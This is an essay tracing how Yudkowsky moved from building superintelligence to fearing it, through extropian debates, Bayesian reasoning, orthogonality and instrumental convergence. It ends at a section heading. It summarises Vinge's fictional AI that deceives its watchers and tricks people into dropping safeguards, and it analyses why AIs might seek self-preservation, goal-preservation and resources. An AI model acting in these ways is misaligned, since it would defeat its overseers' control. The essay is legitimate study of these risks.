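The extropians had a non-Bayesian theory of rationality, which Max More called pancritical rationalism. He took it from the American philosopher W. W. Bartley, who had developed it from the work of his teacher Karl Popper. The theory answers an old puzzle. If every belief needs a reason, then that reason needs a reason too, and the chain either never ends, goes round in a circle or stops at something we accept for no reason. *Comments on the FAQ* (Technotranscendence, 1999) quotes the extropian FAQ, which traced the puzzle to the Greek sceptics. Bartley's answer was that no belief is ever justified. Every belief, including the belief in reason, stays open to criticism, and we keep the ones that survive.

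A list member named Houston objected that this only made a god out of rationality, since people were allowed to criticise it only by rational means. More replied that there was no circle but "only a spiral of argumentation", in which people use reason to refine reason. He didn't care whether a hypothesis came from divine inspiration, drink or a long soak in a hot tub, as long as people tested it properly afterwards. In another post, *Re: Popper's 'Scientific' Irrationalism* (1997), he wrote that the more clearly a theory is open to refutation and still survives testing, the better it is.

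Bayesians can accept most of that advice. Suppose we give a theory a probability of 10%, and it predicts with certainty a result that we would otherwise expect only one time in five. If the prediction comes true, the likelihood ratio is 5, and odds of 1:9 become 5:9, or about 36%. If it fails, the theory's probability falls to zero. If the theory had instead predicted something that happens 95% of the time anyway, success would have raised its probability only to about 10.5%. So a Bayesian also prefers risky predictions. But a pancritical rationalist would say only that the theory had survived a test, without needing the initial 10% or concluding that the theory was now 36% likely to be true.

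More's method lets people criticize each step of Good's or Vinge's argument about superintelligence and take seriously whatever they fail to refute. Someone could come to fear AI that way. But the method doesn't assign probabilities to beliefs, so people can't use it to make the expected-utility argument for acting on a small chance of catastrophe.

### Bayes on the list

The extropians also discussed Bayesian reasoning. In March 1997, after More had presented pancritical rationalism at the first Extro conference, they discussed on their list how much weight to give other people's opinions. *Re: Opinions as Evidence* (Adams, 1997) quotes Hanson's claim that in most formal models, usually Bayesian ones, a person should trust other people's opinions more than his own experience. The reasoning is that another person's opinion is evidence about what that person has seen. If two people started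 from the same prior and each knows what the other thinks, it is hard to explain why they should keep disagreeing.

Curt Adams replied that people disagree all the time and that whole populations are wrong about simple things, so most people can't be anything like Bayesians. He added that judgements that don't match the results of Bayesian methods are "objectively bad". This sounds much like LessWrong, which began a dozen years later. Lee Daniel Crocker objected, asking how anyone could apply such a precise mathematical model to something as messy as human ideas without assuming what he wanted to prove. Hanson replied on 26 March 1997 that Crocker was making the very error under discussion by refusing to give weight to other people's views until they had explained all their evidence to him.

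The discussion continued for years. In May 1997, Hanson said in a later post in the thread that his model covered any factual claim that two people both understood. In another post, Mark Crosby recommended a short introduction to Bayesian inference "for those who might be interested", which suggests that he didn't expect everyone to know the subject. In August 1998, Hal Finney wondered what would happen if people believed that many others were stubbornly irrational. He thought that they might settle into groups with shared opinions (quoted in Hanson, *RE: Cryonics/Nanotech Skepticism*, 1998). According to *Should Rational Bayesian Agents Commonize Priors*, members were still arguing in 2001 about whether rational agents should agree on their priors.

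These posts show that Yudkowsky could have picked up Bayesian ideas on the list, but not that he did. They also don't show how common such talk was, which would take a count of the whole archive. The Bayesianism Hanson defended there would, if anything, have worked against a fear of superintelligence, because someone with an unusual opinion about AI who took his advice would have moved towards what most other people thought.

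### Raymond's account

Eric Raymond's account of where the rationalists' ideas came from hardly mentions the extropians. Raymond helped found the Open Source Initiative and maintains the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, according to Cato Unbound's *Eric S. Raymond*. He is about twenty years older than Yudkowsky. In *Rationalism before the Sequences* (2021), he describes what it was like to look for ways to think more clearly before Yudkowsky wrote the Sequences, his blog essays of 2006 to 2009 on reasoning, science and AI. Raymond found them in General Semantics, analytic philosophy, Zen and science fiction.

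Alfred Korzybski presented General Semantics in the 1930s as a system to keep people from confusing words with the things they stand for. Its best-known maxim is "the map is not the territory". Raymond first learned about it from a book his grandfather gave him. The science fiction included Robert Heinlein's "Gulf" (1949), in which a spy discovers a secret group of ordinary humans who have trained themselves to think faster and better, partly by using an invented language. As a teenager, Raymond wanted to be one of them.

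Much of this is testimony. Raymond remembers his own youth and guesses that dozens or perhaps hundreds of others followed the same path. His friend Nancy Lebovitz, a former LessWrong moderator, said a draft was full of things she already knew, but she was also relying on memory. Raymond admits that he had forgotten his early exchanges with Yudkowsky on a mailing list until he found them while researching the essay. His account of Yudkowsky's reading is second-hand, based on Yudkowsky's own reports and an email conversation between them, though Yudkowsky helped with the essay and could have corrected it.

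Yudkowsky's essay "The Twelve Virtues of Rationality" plainly echoes Korzybski when it describes a map that reflects the territory. A reader quoted in *Eric S. Raymond—Me and Less Wrong* matched other themes from Korzybski to particular posts in the Sequences. Raymond also lists 26 books and essays and marks the 18 that Yudkowsky says he has read. Two of those are about Bayesian probability, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl (1988) and the physicist E. T. Jaynes (1995). The list doesn't include when Yudkowsky read them, so we can't tell from it whether he knew about Bayes before he became interested in superintelligence.

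Raymond deliberately leaves out transhumanist fiction. He says stories about uploading didn't help anyone think better because readers couldn't do anything with them. His account therefore helps explain the rationalists' method but is of little use for tracing their fear, which has its own science fiction. In Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), researchers build a superintelligence from instructions they find in an ancient archive. They watch it for signs of deception and try to isolate it, but it gets into their local network and falsifies what they see. It makes the most cautious people look incompetent and invents emergencies so that the others build more powerful devices with fewer safeguards. Extropians knew the book well enough that Damien Sullivan based a post on its setting during the 1998 debate.

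Vinge isn't on Raymond's list. But Yudkowsky wrote in 1998 that he grew up with *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, the Ed Regis book that Watkins mentions, and then borrowed Vinge's *True Names* from a library. On page 47 he read that human history would reach "a kind of singularity", and he immediately decided how he would spend the rest of his life.

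## How did Yudkowsky come to fear what he had wanted to build?

A few months after he read that page, Yudkowsky put an essay called "Staring into the Singularity" on the web. He announced it to the extropian list on 18 November 1996, in *Sites* (Yudkowsky, 1996), as something of interest to "all humans on the planet Earth". The essay's "Interim Meaning Of Life" was "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" By his own account, it took him another six years to realise that the machine he wanted to build would have killed everyone.

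Yudkowsky told that story in a series of essays on Overcoming Bias in September and October 2008. In them he calls his younger selves Eliezer1997, Eliezer2001 and so on, and uses their mistakes to teach readers how to reason. Some of what he wrote in those earlier years is still online, so we can check parts of the story.

Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for technology went back to childhood. In *Raised in Technophilia* (2008), he recalled his father saying that if the present system had existed a century ago, the authorities would have outlawed cars to protect the saddle industry. At nine he read *A Step Farther Out*, in which the writer Jerry Pournelle argued against people who thought the Earth was running out of resources. He therefore probably already had much of his optimism when he came to the extropians.

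### The machine he had in mind

By 1998 he had a design for a seed AI, a program that could understand and rewrite its own code. He set it out in "Coding a Transhuman AI", a document of about 200 kilobytes. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) explained that the document grew out of his attempt to answer Max More's doubt that human-level machines would quickly surpass us.

Yudkowsky answered with a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which the program makes its own code more efficient and so becomes more intelligent on the same hardware. He expected the program to get stuck for a while before it understood its own architecture, and then to quickly pass the human level. He granted that More could be right, since all humans have roughly the same intelligence and that level might be a natural sticking point, but he thought a machine would stay there for ten years at most.

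Yudkowsky wanted this machine to discover what was worth doing, rather than pursue a purpose its makers had chosen. It would start with "Interim" goals, which meant working towards whatever that might turn out to be, until it was intelligent enough to find out and act on the answer. He didn't know what it would find, although he thought pleasure was the most plausible candidate. He warned that programming in arbitrary goals was unlikely to work and "incredibly dangerous", and that nobody should try it.

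### If nothing matters, nothing is lost

An argument about morality made him think it was right to build such a machine. He reconstructed it in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), and it goes roughly like this:

1. Either something is truly worth doing or nothing is.
2. If nothing is, then every outcome has a value of zero, and this possibility can't favour one action over another.
3. We should therefore act as if something is worth doing, even though we don't know what it is.
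4. Philosophers have argued about what it is for 2,500 years, so the problem is probably too hard for humans.
5. A superintelligence could solve the problem and would act on the answer.
6. We should therefore build one.

Yudkowsky also argued that anyone who objected that the machine would wipe out humanity must mean one of two things. Either wiping out humanity is the right thing to do, in which case the machine should do it, or nothing is right, in which case there is nothing wrong with building the machine.

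Steps 2 and 3 are an expected-utility calculation. If the probability that something is worth doing is p, then the expected value of an action is

p × (its value if something is worth doing) + (1 − p) × 0

Suppose that if something is worth doing, building the machine has a value of 100 and not building it has a value of 20, and that if nothing is worth doing, both have a value of 0. If the probability that something is worth doing is 90%, the expected values are 90 and 18. If it is only 1%, they are 1 and 0.2. In both cases, building the machine has five times the expected value of not building it.

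The arithmetic is right, but step 1 leaves out a possibility. There may be no moral truth that would motivate every possible mind, even though people still care whether they live or die. A superintelligence might then find no reason to spare us, and we would lose something that matters to us. Suppose this possibility has a probability of 50%, and that building the machine would then have a value of −1,000 and not building it a value of 0. If the other figures stay the same, the expected value of building it becomes 50 − 500 = −450, and the expected value of not building it is 10.

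In 2008 Yudkowsky found the error in much the same place. He had assumed that an argument that could compel any mind to act was the same as what people mean by "right". He had also thought of utility as something outcomes contain, rather than a way of comparing them. A case in which every outcome is worth 100 would cancel out just as well as one in which every outcome is worth zero, so the cancelling did not depend on life being meaningless.

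Yudkowsky said he didn't trust this reconstruction, since memory is fallible and he found his old writings too painful to reread. But the 1998 page supports it. In a list of ways the Singularity might turn out, he gave "Life is meaningless" a moderate probability and said he didn't worry about it because "it cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations".

This matters for the dispute about Bayesian reasoning because Yudkowsky first used expected utility to argue that he needn't worry about this catastrophe, even though expected utility is part of the standard case for worrying about unlikely catastrophes.

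### Bostrom's objection

Step 5 was the other weak point, and Nick Bostrom challenged it in a 1998 post, to which Yudkowsky (1998) replied on 6 December. Bostrom doubted that a superintelligence would have to be moral. He wrote that some very intelligent people are wicked, and that a machine might know what is good without caring about it. He wanted its makers to build in strong moral drives, including a high value on human survival, and to take as many precautions as they had time for.

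Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He asked Bostrom to define "human", and warned that if the definition was too rigid, the machine might keep us alive for billions of years, screaming endlessly, and forbid us to change ourselves even enough to relieve our boredom. He thought small errors in a machine's starting values would cancel out if the machine was looking for the truth, but might grow until we lived in a hell if it was following orders. He admitted that superintelligences not bound by morality would be "a REAL problem", but saw no way of finding out "short of trying it".

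Bostrom had added that, moral or not, we would want to make sure the machines were kind to us. Yudkowsky answered that doing so would be "every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death".

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky explained why he trusted the machine to find the truth. He wrote that "questions of morality are questions of truth", and that truths would survive better than lies as a machine redesigned its own mind. If a redesign removed a goal that rested on good reasons, the machine could work it out again, but it would have no reason to restore a goal that someone had imposed. He gave an 85% chance that beyond some level of intelligence the rational goals were certain to win.

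The usual reply is that a machine has a reason to keep whatever goal it has. If its goal is to make park benches, to use Bostrom's example from the same year, it can predict that it would make fewer of them without that goal, so it will avoid losing the goal. A reader named Roko mentioned this property of rational agents in a comment on Yudkowsky's later essay *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), but he doubted that minds in general tend to become such agents.

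In 1998, Yudkowsky already believed that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals would be a catastrophe, and that people would probably choose badly. But he wasn't afraid, because he thought a machine left to find its own goals would find the right ones. Once he gave up that belief, the same warning about a badly defined "human" became a reason to think that building a superintelligence was extremely dangerous.

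Yudkowsky was also already estimating the probability of events that had never happened. He told Bostrom that built-in constraints on AI had a 1% chance of getting us to "paradise" in a case where we would otherwise be exterminated. Imposing lasting constraints on people's own goals as well would reduce that chance by "another factor of 100", to 1 in 10,000. Rationalists later became known for this kind of estimate, but he was using it to argue against precautions.

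### The institute and the first doubt

Yudkowsky and his backers founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to build a superintelligence sooner. In *The Plan to Singularity*, written at about that time, he said he wasn't speculating about the future he described: "I intend to spend my life making it real." He had already told readers in *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life* (Yudkowsky, 1999), which he updated in 2000, that humanity's role in the cosmos was "to become or create our successors".

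Yudkowsky described the strategy more bluntly in *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth* (2008). He wrote that until 2000 the whole idea had been to get any superintelligence at all, as fast as possible. He would have liked a Manhattan Project that tried every approach at once.

The first doubt came that same year, according to *That Tiny Note of Discord* (2008). It occurred to him that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life was meaningless. His answer was that if life was meaningless, it wouldn't be particularly right to respect their preferences. But then he noticed a practical problem, because these people had a reason to oppose his project now and to support a rival that would respect their wishes. The resulting conflict could spoil things even if life did have a meaning.

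One of these people was Brian Atkins, who was paying for the institute. Yudkowsky thought Atkins would probably prefer not to die, and didn't want to take his money for something he might regret supporting. So Yudkowsky began to work out what morality one could give a machine in case it didn't discover one for itself.

By this account, Yudkowsky started working on AI safety to avoid a conflict, to be honest with a donor and to patch a small hole in a theory he thought was otherwise perfect, rather than out of fear. He later concluded that his reasons hadn't mattered. Before he started this work, he had treated morality as a mystery that the machine would solve. Now he had to think about how to write a morality into a program, and in doing so he found out how hard it was.

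### The treatise of 2001

On 15 June 2001 the institute formally launched *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a treatise of some 280 pages. In it, Yudkowsky (2001) used the term Friendly AI for machines that act to benefit humans and not to harm them, however intelligent they become. He ruled out any solution that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false, because such solutions would fail in the long run. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain the machine by force. If its makers failed, the harm could be arbitrarily large, and the stakes were "simply, the future of humanity".

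Two and a half years after calling it immoral to make sure that machines would be kind to us, Yudkowsky wrote a book about how to do something very close to that.

He still thought the problem was manageable. The treatise contains an example that became typical of later warnings. Someone asks an AI to solve the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, and the AI turns the solar system into computing material, exterminating humanity in the process. Yudkowsky attributed this sort of story to sceptics and replied that it disturbs us only because we all know that the AI is behaving badly. In his view, people use complicated mental machinery to make that judgement, and the problem might go away if someone could build an AI that fully understood it. This reply is not very reassuring, because an AI could understand that we would object and still not care, as Bostrom had pointed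 out in 1998.

The contents list for the treatise's policy chapter marks regulation and relinquishment (giving up the technology) with minus signs and "Selective Support" with a plus. This is consistent with *Fighting a Rearguard Action*, in which Yudkowsky recalled that in 2001 he had revisited his old arguments against banning or controlling new technologies. He gave up the idea of an open-source Manhattan Project, but his plan otherwise hardly changed, and the institute was still to start writing code as soon as it had enough money.

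He blamed this partly on changing his mind too gradually. Friendly AI began as a contingency plan for the "unlikely event" that his moral theory was wrong. Because he had a backup, he could admit a 10% chance that he had been wrong, and later a 20% chance, without a crisis. Each time, he repaired the arguments for his old plan and carried on with it.

Yudkowsky, a leading advocate of Bayesian reasoning, saw his small revisions as a psychological problem. He thought that a single large shock would have made him reconsider everything, and that a series of small ones let him avoid it. A Bayesian should still move from 10% to 20% if the evidence supports it, so his mistake seems to have been in what he did with the numbers. If there is even a 10% chance that a plan rests on a false assumption, and everyone dies if it does, an expected-utility calculation already gives a strong reason to stop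 and check.

### Late 2002

In 2002 Yudkowsky put a draft paper online about the levels of organisation in the human mind. An acquaintance named Emil Gilliam asked whether he was modelling his AI too closely on people. Yudkowsky replied that a "Completely Alien Mind Design" was probably too difficult for human engineers, because they wouldn't understand what they were building. He later wrote in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that he had still been treating the human mind as his starting point at the time.

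He says that a science fiction story he was trying to write changed this. Its plot involved a physical effect that forced a particular outcome to happen, which meant that the events leading up to it had to happen too. The effect had no mind, but it still narrowed the possible futures to a few. Yudkowsky already thought of natural selection and human intelligence as opposites. Comparing them with this third example showed him what all three had in common. He called each an optimisation process, something that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible".

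Seen this way, a superintelligence's two main parts are a model that predicts the outcome of each action it could take and a utility function that gives every outcome a score. The machine takes the action whose predicted outcome scores best. Nothing in the model determines what the scores should be, so a better model makes the machine better at getting whatever it scores highly, whether that is human happiness or paperclips. In 2001 Yudkowsky hadn't been sure that a superintelligence could fill the universe with paperclips, but now he thought it clearly could.

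He then concluded that his old design would have turned everything within its reach into general-purpose tools, such as "computers without programs to run". He doesn't spell out his reasoning, but presumably a machine that hasn't yet determined what is worth doing would collect resources useful for almost any purpose, such as energy and computing power. If there were no moral truth for it to find, it would never stop collecting them, and it could use the atoms in our bodies as well as any others.

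Roko objected in the comments that not every mind works like this. Humans, for example, don't maximise a utility function, and he thought it dangerous to assume that a superintelligence must. Yudkowsky agreed about humans. Given this objection, Yudkowsky's insight shows only that someone could build a brilliant machine with terrible goals, not that every superintelligence would have such goals. That was still enough to refute his earlier argument, which required every superintelligence to be good.

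*The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008) describes how Yudkowsky felt when he made the discovery, which he dates to late 2002. He had known for years that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity and had accepted in theory that an AI project might fail. But he compares himself to a teenager who agrees that car accidents kill people and doesn't wear a seat belt. He hadn't believed "on a gut level, that Nature was allowed to kill me".

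He decided to stop and admit that he wasn't ready to write code. He says researchers lose a great deal of status by admitting this in a field where people expect either a program or a start-up. He had once argued that it was reasonable to accept some risk and go ahead without complete knowledge, but he now thought that he should not have gone ahead until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

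This rule is stricter than expected utility, which would let someone go ahead if the gains were likely and large enough. Yudkowsky had come to distrust clever arguments for taking a risk, including his own. He describes how he saw a flaw in a design, and then a possibility became emotionally real to him. He doesn't report that new evidence raised a numerical estimate.

### How far can we trust the memoirs?

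In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky admits that people who were there had already corrected him once, and that he isn't sure what order the events happened in, "let alone what year". One commenter thought most of the events had happened about a year earlier than he said. The commenter also remembered feeling "intense relief" when the treatise came out in late 2000 or early 2001, which would have to have been one of the drafts that circulated before June. If the commenter is right, at least one person who followed Yudkowsky's work was worried about it before he was.

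*Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, a LessWrong page that Yudkowsky edited with a colleague named Ruby, shifts the date in the other direction, placing the "final catastrophic enlightenment" in 2003. The beginning of the story is also uncertain. The 2008 essays date the fatal AI design to 1997, but according to *Singularity Analysis*, he wrote "Coding a Transhuman AI" while trying to answer a question that More raised in the 1998 debate. He may have had an earlier sketch in mind, or he may have misdated the design by a year.

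Even some of the wording is later than 2008. In the copies of the essays on the site Read the Sequences, the younger Yudkowsky is raising money for "MIRI", a name the institute only adopted in 2013. Somebody has revised the text, probably just to update the names.

The purpose of the essays is a bigger problem than the dates. Yudkowsky was teaching readers that vague thinking can be fatal and that people should abandon a mistaken plan all at once, so he had a reason to remember his own life as an example. A few years earlier, on 29 December 2004, he had drawn a different lesson from the same mistake. He told a mailing list that people's answers tend to change with the questions others ask them, and he apparently offered his old belief in "the inevitable benevolence" of superintelligences as an example.

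That post also counts in his favour, because it shows that he didn't invent the change of mind in 2008. The story is embarrassing to him, and he published it where people who had known him could object. The older documents also confirm some of its most surprising parts, including that he argued that a meaningless universe cancels out and that he was hostile to precautions in 1998.

The documents fit less well with his claim that the danger became clear suddenly. In *Fighting a Rearguard Action* he remembered assuming, until about 2000, that progress towards superintelligence was good "without a hint of danger". But in 1998 he had written that if the machines needed atoms for something and didn't consider humans valuable, "we're dead". He saw excellent arguments on both sides of each question and said he hadn't "the vaguest idea" which were right. He accepted this because he thought machines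 that killed us would be acting on the ultimate good.

Similarly, he later remembered treating Friendly AI as only a contingency plan in 2001, yet he wrote in that year's treatise that humanity's future depended on it. Both times, he had seen more danger than he later remembered. The break in 2002 was therefore probably less sharp than he remembered, and more of it may have been a change in what he cared about. A dated announcement from 2002 or 2003 that the institute was putting off writing code would be the best check on when he stopped.

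### Which came first, Bayes or the fear?

If Yudkowsky's essays are roughly right, he recognised the problem of Friendly AI before Bayesian reasoning became central to his thinking. He wrote in *That Tiny Note of Discord* that when he first took up the problem in 2000, he valued what he called technical thinking but hadn't yet "formulated a Bayesian view of it". In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* (2008), he recalled accepting the label "Bayesian" as soon as he heard of it. But in 2001 he still saw Bayes' rule as a useful tool and didn't yet see probability theory as a law that all good reasoning must follow.

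The treatise of 2001 fits this description. Its chapter on how to design the machine's goals has a section of about nine pages called "Bayesian Reinforcement". In psychology, reinforcement means learning from reward and punishment. A Bayesian version would presumably treat the results of an action as evidence about what the action does. A good result would raise the machine's probability that the action helps people, which would make the machine more likely to repeat it, without needing anything like pleasure.

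Used this way, Bayes' theorem is part of the machine, not a premise of the case for worrying about it. Yudkowsky makes that case in the opening pages, where he argues that an AI might quickly improve itself far past the human level and that the consequences of failure have no upper limit. He doesn't put a probability on failure there.

The origin of his stronger fear is less clear. It came at about the same time as his full conversion to Bayesian thinking, and he couldn't remember whether he had read E. T. Jaynes's book on probability before or after the realisation of late 2002. He also gave two explanations of why he abandoned his plan. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, published on 30 September 2008, he wrote that he stopped because he saw what his old proposals would have done. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment*, published five days later, he wrote that he stopped because his theories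 fell far short of the standard of rigour he had found in Jaynes. Both may be true. He could have become afraid for the first reason without Bayesian ideas, but the second explanation makes them part of why he gave up his plan.

The science fiction story supports the first explanation, since he reached the idea of an optimisation process by comparing three examples, without calculating any probabilities. Decision theory could still have influenced him. Decision theorists describe a rational agent as a predictive model combined with a utility function, and he may already have been thinking in those terms when he looked back at his design. He took up probability theory and decision theory in earnest after he stopped, because he hoped to extend them to a machine that could reason about itself and change its own code.

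## What did Bayesian and decision theory add to the argument?

Yudkowsky was using Bayes' rule before he thought of it as a law that all good reasoning must follow. In *My Bayesian Enlightenment* he describes how a probability puzzle, a scanned psychology paper and a physicist's book changed his mind.

In the puzzle, a mathematician mentions that she has two children, at least one of them a boy, and you have to work out the probability that both are boys. Before she speaks, the probability of two boys is 1/4 and the probability of one child of each sex is 1/2. A mother of two boys has to mention a boy, but a mother with one of each is equally likely to mention the girl, so only half of the mothers with one of each would make this remark. The two possibilities now have equal weight, 1/4 each, so the answer is 1/2. If you had asked her whether at least one was a boy and she had said yes, the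 answer would be 1/3, because every mother with one of each would also have said yes.

Yudkowsky worked out the answer of 1/2 for himself, and someone told him this was the Bayesian answer. Orthodox statisticians, this person said, would answer 1/3 because they refuse to guess how likely she was to mention a boy. Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone could do statistics another way. But at the time he didn't think intelligence had mathematical laws.

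Yudkowsky found the research on biases by accident. A web page on behavioural economics mentioned experiments that startled him so much that he emailed the page's author to ask if they were real. The author sent him a scan of a 1973 paper by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, two Israeli psychologists who studied systematic errors of judgement. Emil Gilliam, who had also questioned Yudkowsky's AI design, later bought him the standard collection of such papers.

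Yudkowsky described one of these errors to the science journalist Horgan in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. In 1982, one group of professional forecasters estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations would then break down completely. A second group gave a lower probability for the breakdown alone. This is an error because two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen alone. Psychologists could call it a mistake only because they could compare the estimates with probability theory. Yudkowsky says that seeing Bayes used as the "gold standard" moved him forward, though "not all the way there".

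This research applies equally to fears and hopes about AI. If an argument has five independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all five are right is only about 33%. When Horgan asked Yudkowsky if he might become a superintelligent cyborg, Yudkowsky applied the same rule to that hopeful story and asked why anyone would add the cyborg. He also warned about vivid detail alongside his own image of nanomachines killing people in their sleep.

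*Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, finally convinced him. He can't remember whether he read it before or after he changed his mind in late 2002, and the book's date doesn't show which. Cambridge University Press published it in 2003, but Raymond's reading list dates it to 1995, so some version was available much earlier.

### Jaynes's standard

In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) argued that people who work with probability keep treating something in their own heads as a property of the world, a mistake he called the Mind Projection Fallacy. In one form of the fallacy, a person who doesn't know what will happen concludes that the outcome itself is undetermined. For Jaynes, a probability describes what someone knows, so it can apply to a single event as well as to a long run of them. Davis made the same point to Metz in August 2025. Metz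 had once said on a podcast that because nobody knows the future, "we can make any claim we want", and Davis answered with the rationalist slogan that a blank map does not correspond to a blank territory.

Jaynes thought that AI researchers were suffering from neglecting this. Some of their programs attached a "confidence factor" to each statement, which the researchers insisted was not a probability. Suppose a program has such factors for "the patient's temperature is above 101" and "the patient has been resting for an hour", and needs one for both together. Jaynes found that programs commonly took the smaller number, multiplied the two or averaged them, and that one program offered its users seven methods.

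Suppose 20% of patients have the temperature and 50% have been resting. The three methods give 20%, 10% and 35%. The last is impossible, since patients with both can't outnumber patients with the temperature. The right answer depends on how many of the feverish patients have been resting. If 90% of them have, it is 18%, and if only 10% have, it is 2%. None of the three methods uses this number. Jaynes relied on a theorem by another physicist, Richard Cox, to argue that anyone who measures plausibility with numbers must combine them by the rules of probability or end up with contradictions.

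Yudkowsky was struck by how Jaynes would calculate a result in several ways and get the same number each time. He wrote that this was "Not an answer, but *the* answer." When he asked people for their plans to make AI safe, they often made one up on the spot, and no two plans agreed. He noticed that people who say "I don't see why this would fail" are only reporting their own ignorance. His own designs were no better. He decided to keep only what he understood so deeply that he could see no other way of doing it. Nothing he had written met that standard, so he threw it all out.

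The standard explains why Yudkowsky rejected his designs, but it doesn't show that they were dangerous. The comparison with Jaynes is also loose. Cox's theorem gives a reason to think that rival rules for combining probabilities go wrong, but no theorem shows that there is only one safe way to build an AI. Jaynes mainly led Yudkowsky to raise his estimate of how hard the job would be. He might have learned the same thing, without any Bayesian theory, from an engineer who had worked on bridges or reactors.

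Jaynes wasn't warning about superintelligence. He predicted that AI would "continue to stumble about" until researchers accepted Bayesian theory. That looks wrong now, because the dominant neural networks mostly don't assign explicit probabilities to hypotheses. Yudkowsky's answer, which he gave to Horgan, is that any process that reliably ends up with accurate beliefs has "Bayesian structure buried somewhere inside it", just as every car engine obeys the laws of thermodynamics. This may be true, but it makes the claim much harder to test.

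### Beliefs in one place, goals in another

Decision theorists combine Bayesian beliefs with a utility function. Their ideal agent revises its probabilities by Bayes' theorem as evidence comes in, and then takes the action with the highest expected utility:

expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

Two machines could monitor the same river and calculate, from the same evidence, an 80% chance that opening a sluice will flood the valley below. If one scores a dry valley at 1 and a flooded one at 0, and the other does the reverse, the first will keep the sluice shut and the second will open it. Better evidence that raises the probability to 99% would strengthen the case for each machine's choice, but they would still choose opposite actions.

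We can turn this into a short derivation:

1. Evidence changes the agent's probabilities, through Bayes' theorem.
2. Bayes' theorem contains no utilities, so evidence doesn't change the utility function.
3. The theory allows any consistent utility function.
4. An agent can therefore have perfectly accurate beliefs and any goal at all.

The conclusion is close to what Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. He had illustrated the idea with park benches in 1998. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. He borrowed the British philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on a Wednesday. We might call him irrational, but he could still be excellent at planning, and a machine's power comes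 from its planning.

In 1998, Yudkowsky expected an agent's probabilities to correct its utilities, so that more accurate beliefs would lead to better goals. But even if moral truths exist, an ideal agent could learn them as it learns the height of a mountain, and not act on them. Yudkowsky later made this point to Horgan, who hoped that superintelligent beings would see that violence is stupid. Yudkowsky said that an AI that wants paperclips isn't making an error, because it is answering a different question from the one we ask when we wonder what we should do.

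The derivation doesn't show that real minds keep beliefs and goals separate, because decision theorists build that separation into their definition of an agent. People's values often change as they learn things, and a machine's might too. The distinction is also much older than decision theory. Yudkowsky credited it to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that a belief can't move anyone to act without a desire.

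Bostrom didn't want his argument to depend on Hume either. He pointed out that the thesis would hold even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, as long as a machine could be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs, or could have other desires strong enough to override them. It could also hold for a mind so alien that it had nothing we would recognise as beliefs and desires. He allowed some exceptions, such as a mind that badly wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

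Still, the orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely anyone is to build a brilliant machine with terrible goals. Bostrom went a little further by suggesting that a machine that only counts grains of sand would be easier to build than one with human values, but this is a claim about engineering.

In a reply published with Yudkowsky's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen objected to Yudkowsky's claim that programmers who want an AI to discover the orbits of the planets need to know only the mathematics of Bayesian probability. Allen called this "facile" and asked whether Bayesian theory could also discover "nice" AI, and if not, why not. The derivation above suggests that a Bayesian machine could discover what people find nice, as it could any other fact about the world, but its makers would still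 have to give it the goal of acting that way.

### The same means for different ends

Suppose that a machine can seize some resources, such as money or computers, or leave them alone. If it seizes them, it has a 90% chance of producing 1,000 units of whatever its goal is to produce. If it leaves them, it has a 99% chance of producing 100 units. A failure produces nothing. Seizing them is less likely to succeed, but it produces 900 units on average, about nine times the 99 expected from leaving them alone. This is true whether the units are paperclips, cured patients or digits of pi. Seizing the resources would still be the better choice if the attempt failed nine times in ten, since a 10% chance of 1,000 units gives an average of 100, which is still more than 99.

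This is the idea behind instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means. But "whatever it wants" depends on two unstated assumptions, that more is always better and that nothing in the machine's goals counts against seizing things. The table shows what happens without these assumptions.

| What the machine values | Seizing the resources | Leaving them alone |
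|---|---|---|
| As many units as possible | 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 | 0.99 × 100 = 99 |
| Having at least 100 units, with no value on more | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| As many units as possible, minus 900 for seizing anything | 900 − 900 = 0 | 99 |

In the second and third rows, the machine leaves the resources alone. Bostrom knew that modest goals might seem safe, but he thought that a machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources afterward to keep checking the count. That follows if gathering resources has no downside and no other action would serve the machine's goal better. In the example above, however, seizing resources raises the chance of failure.

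Bostrom listed five things that agents with many different goals would have reason to want: survival, keeping their present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He noted exceptions to several of these. An agent that can prove to others what its goals are might change those goals to make a deal, and one with reliable expert advice might not need to think better. He compared the second case to the sea squirt, whose larva swims about until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

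Yudkowsky was similarly careful in his interview with Horgan. He expected "partial but not total convergence" on seeking matter and energy, and said that people could pick a machine that doesn't want to hurt us if they understood the possible designs well enough. He fears that they won't have that understanding.

The paperclip example needs very little decision theory. Even without uncertainty, a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible would choose 1,000 over 100. Expected utility lets us compare a riskier plan with a safer one and see that the machine might accept a large risk of failure. That makes the prediction more precise and more worrying, but the machine's basic reason to seek resources is the same.

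### Omohundro's chess robot

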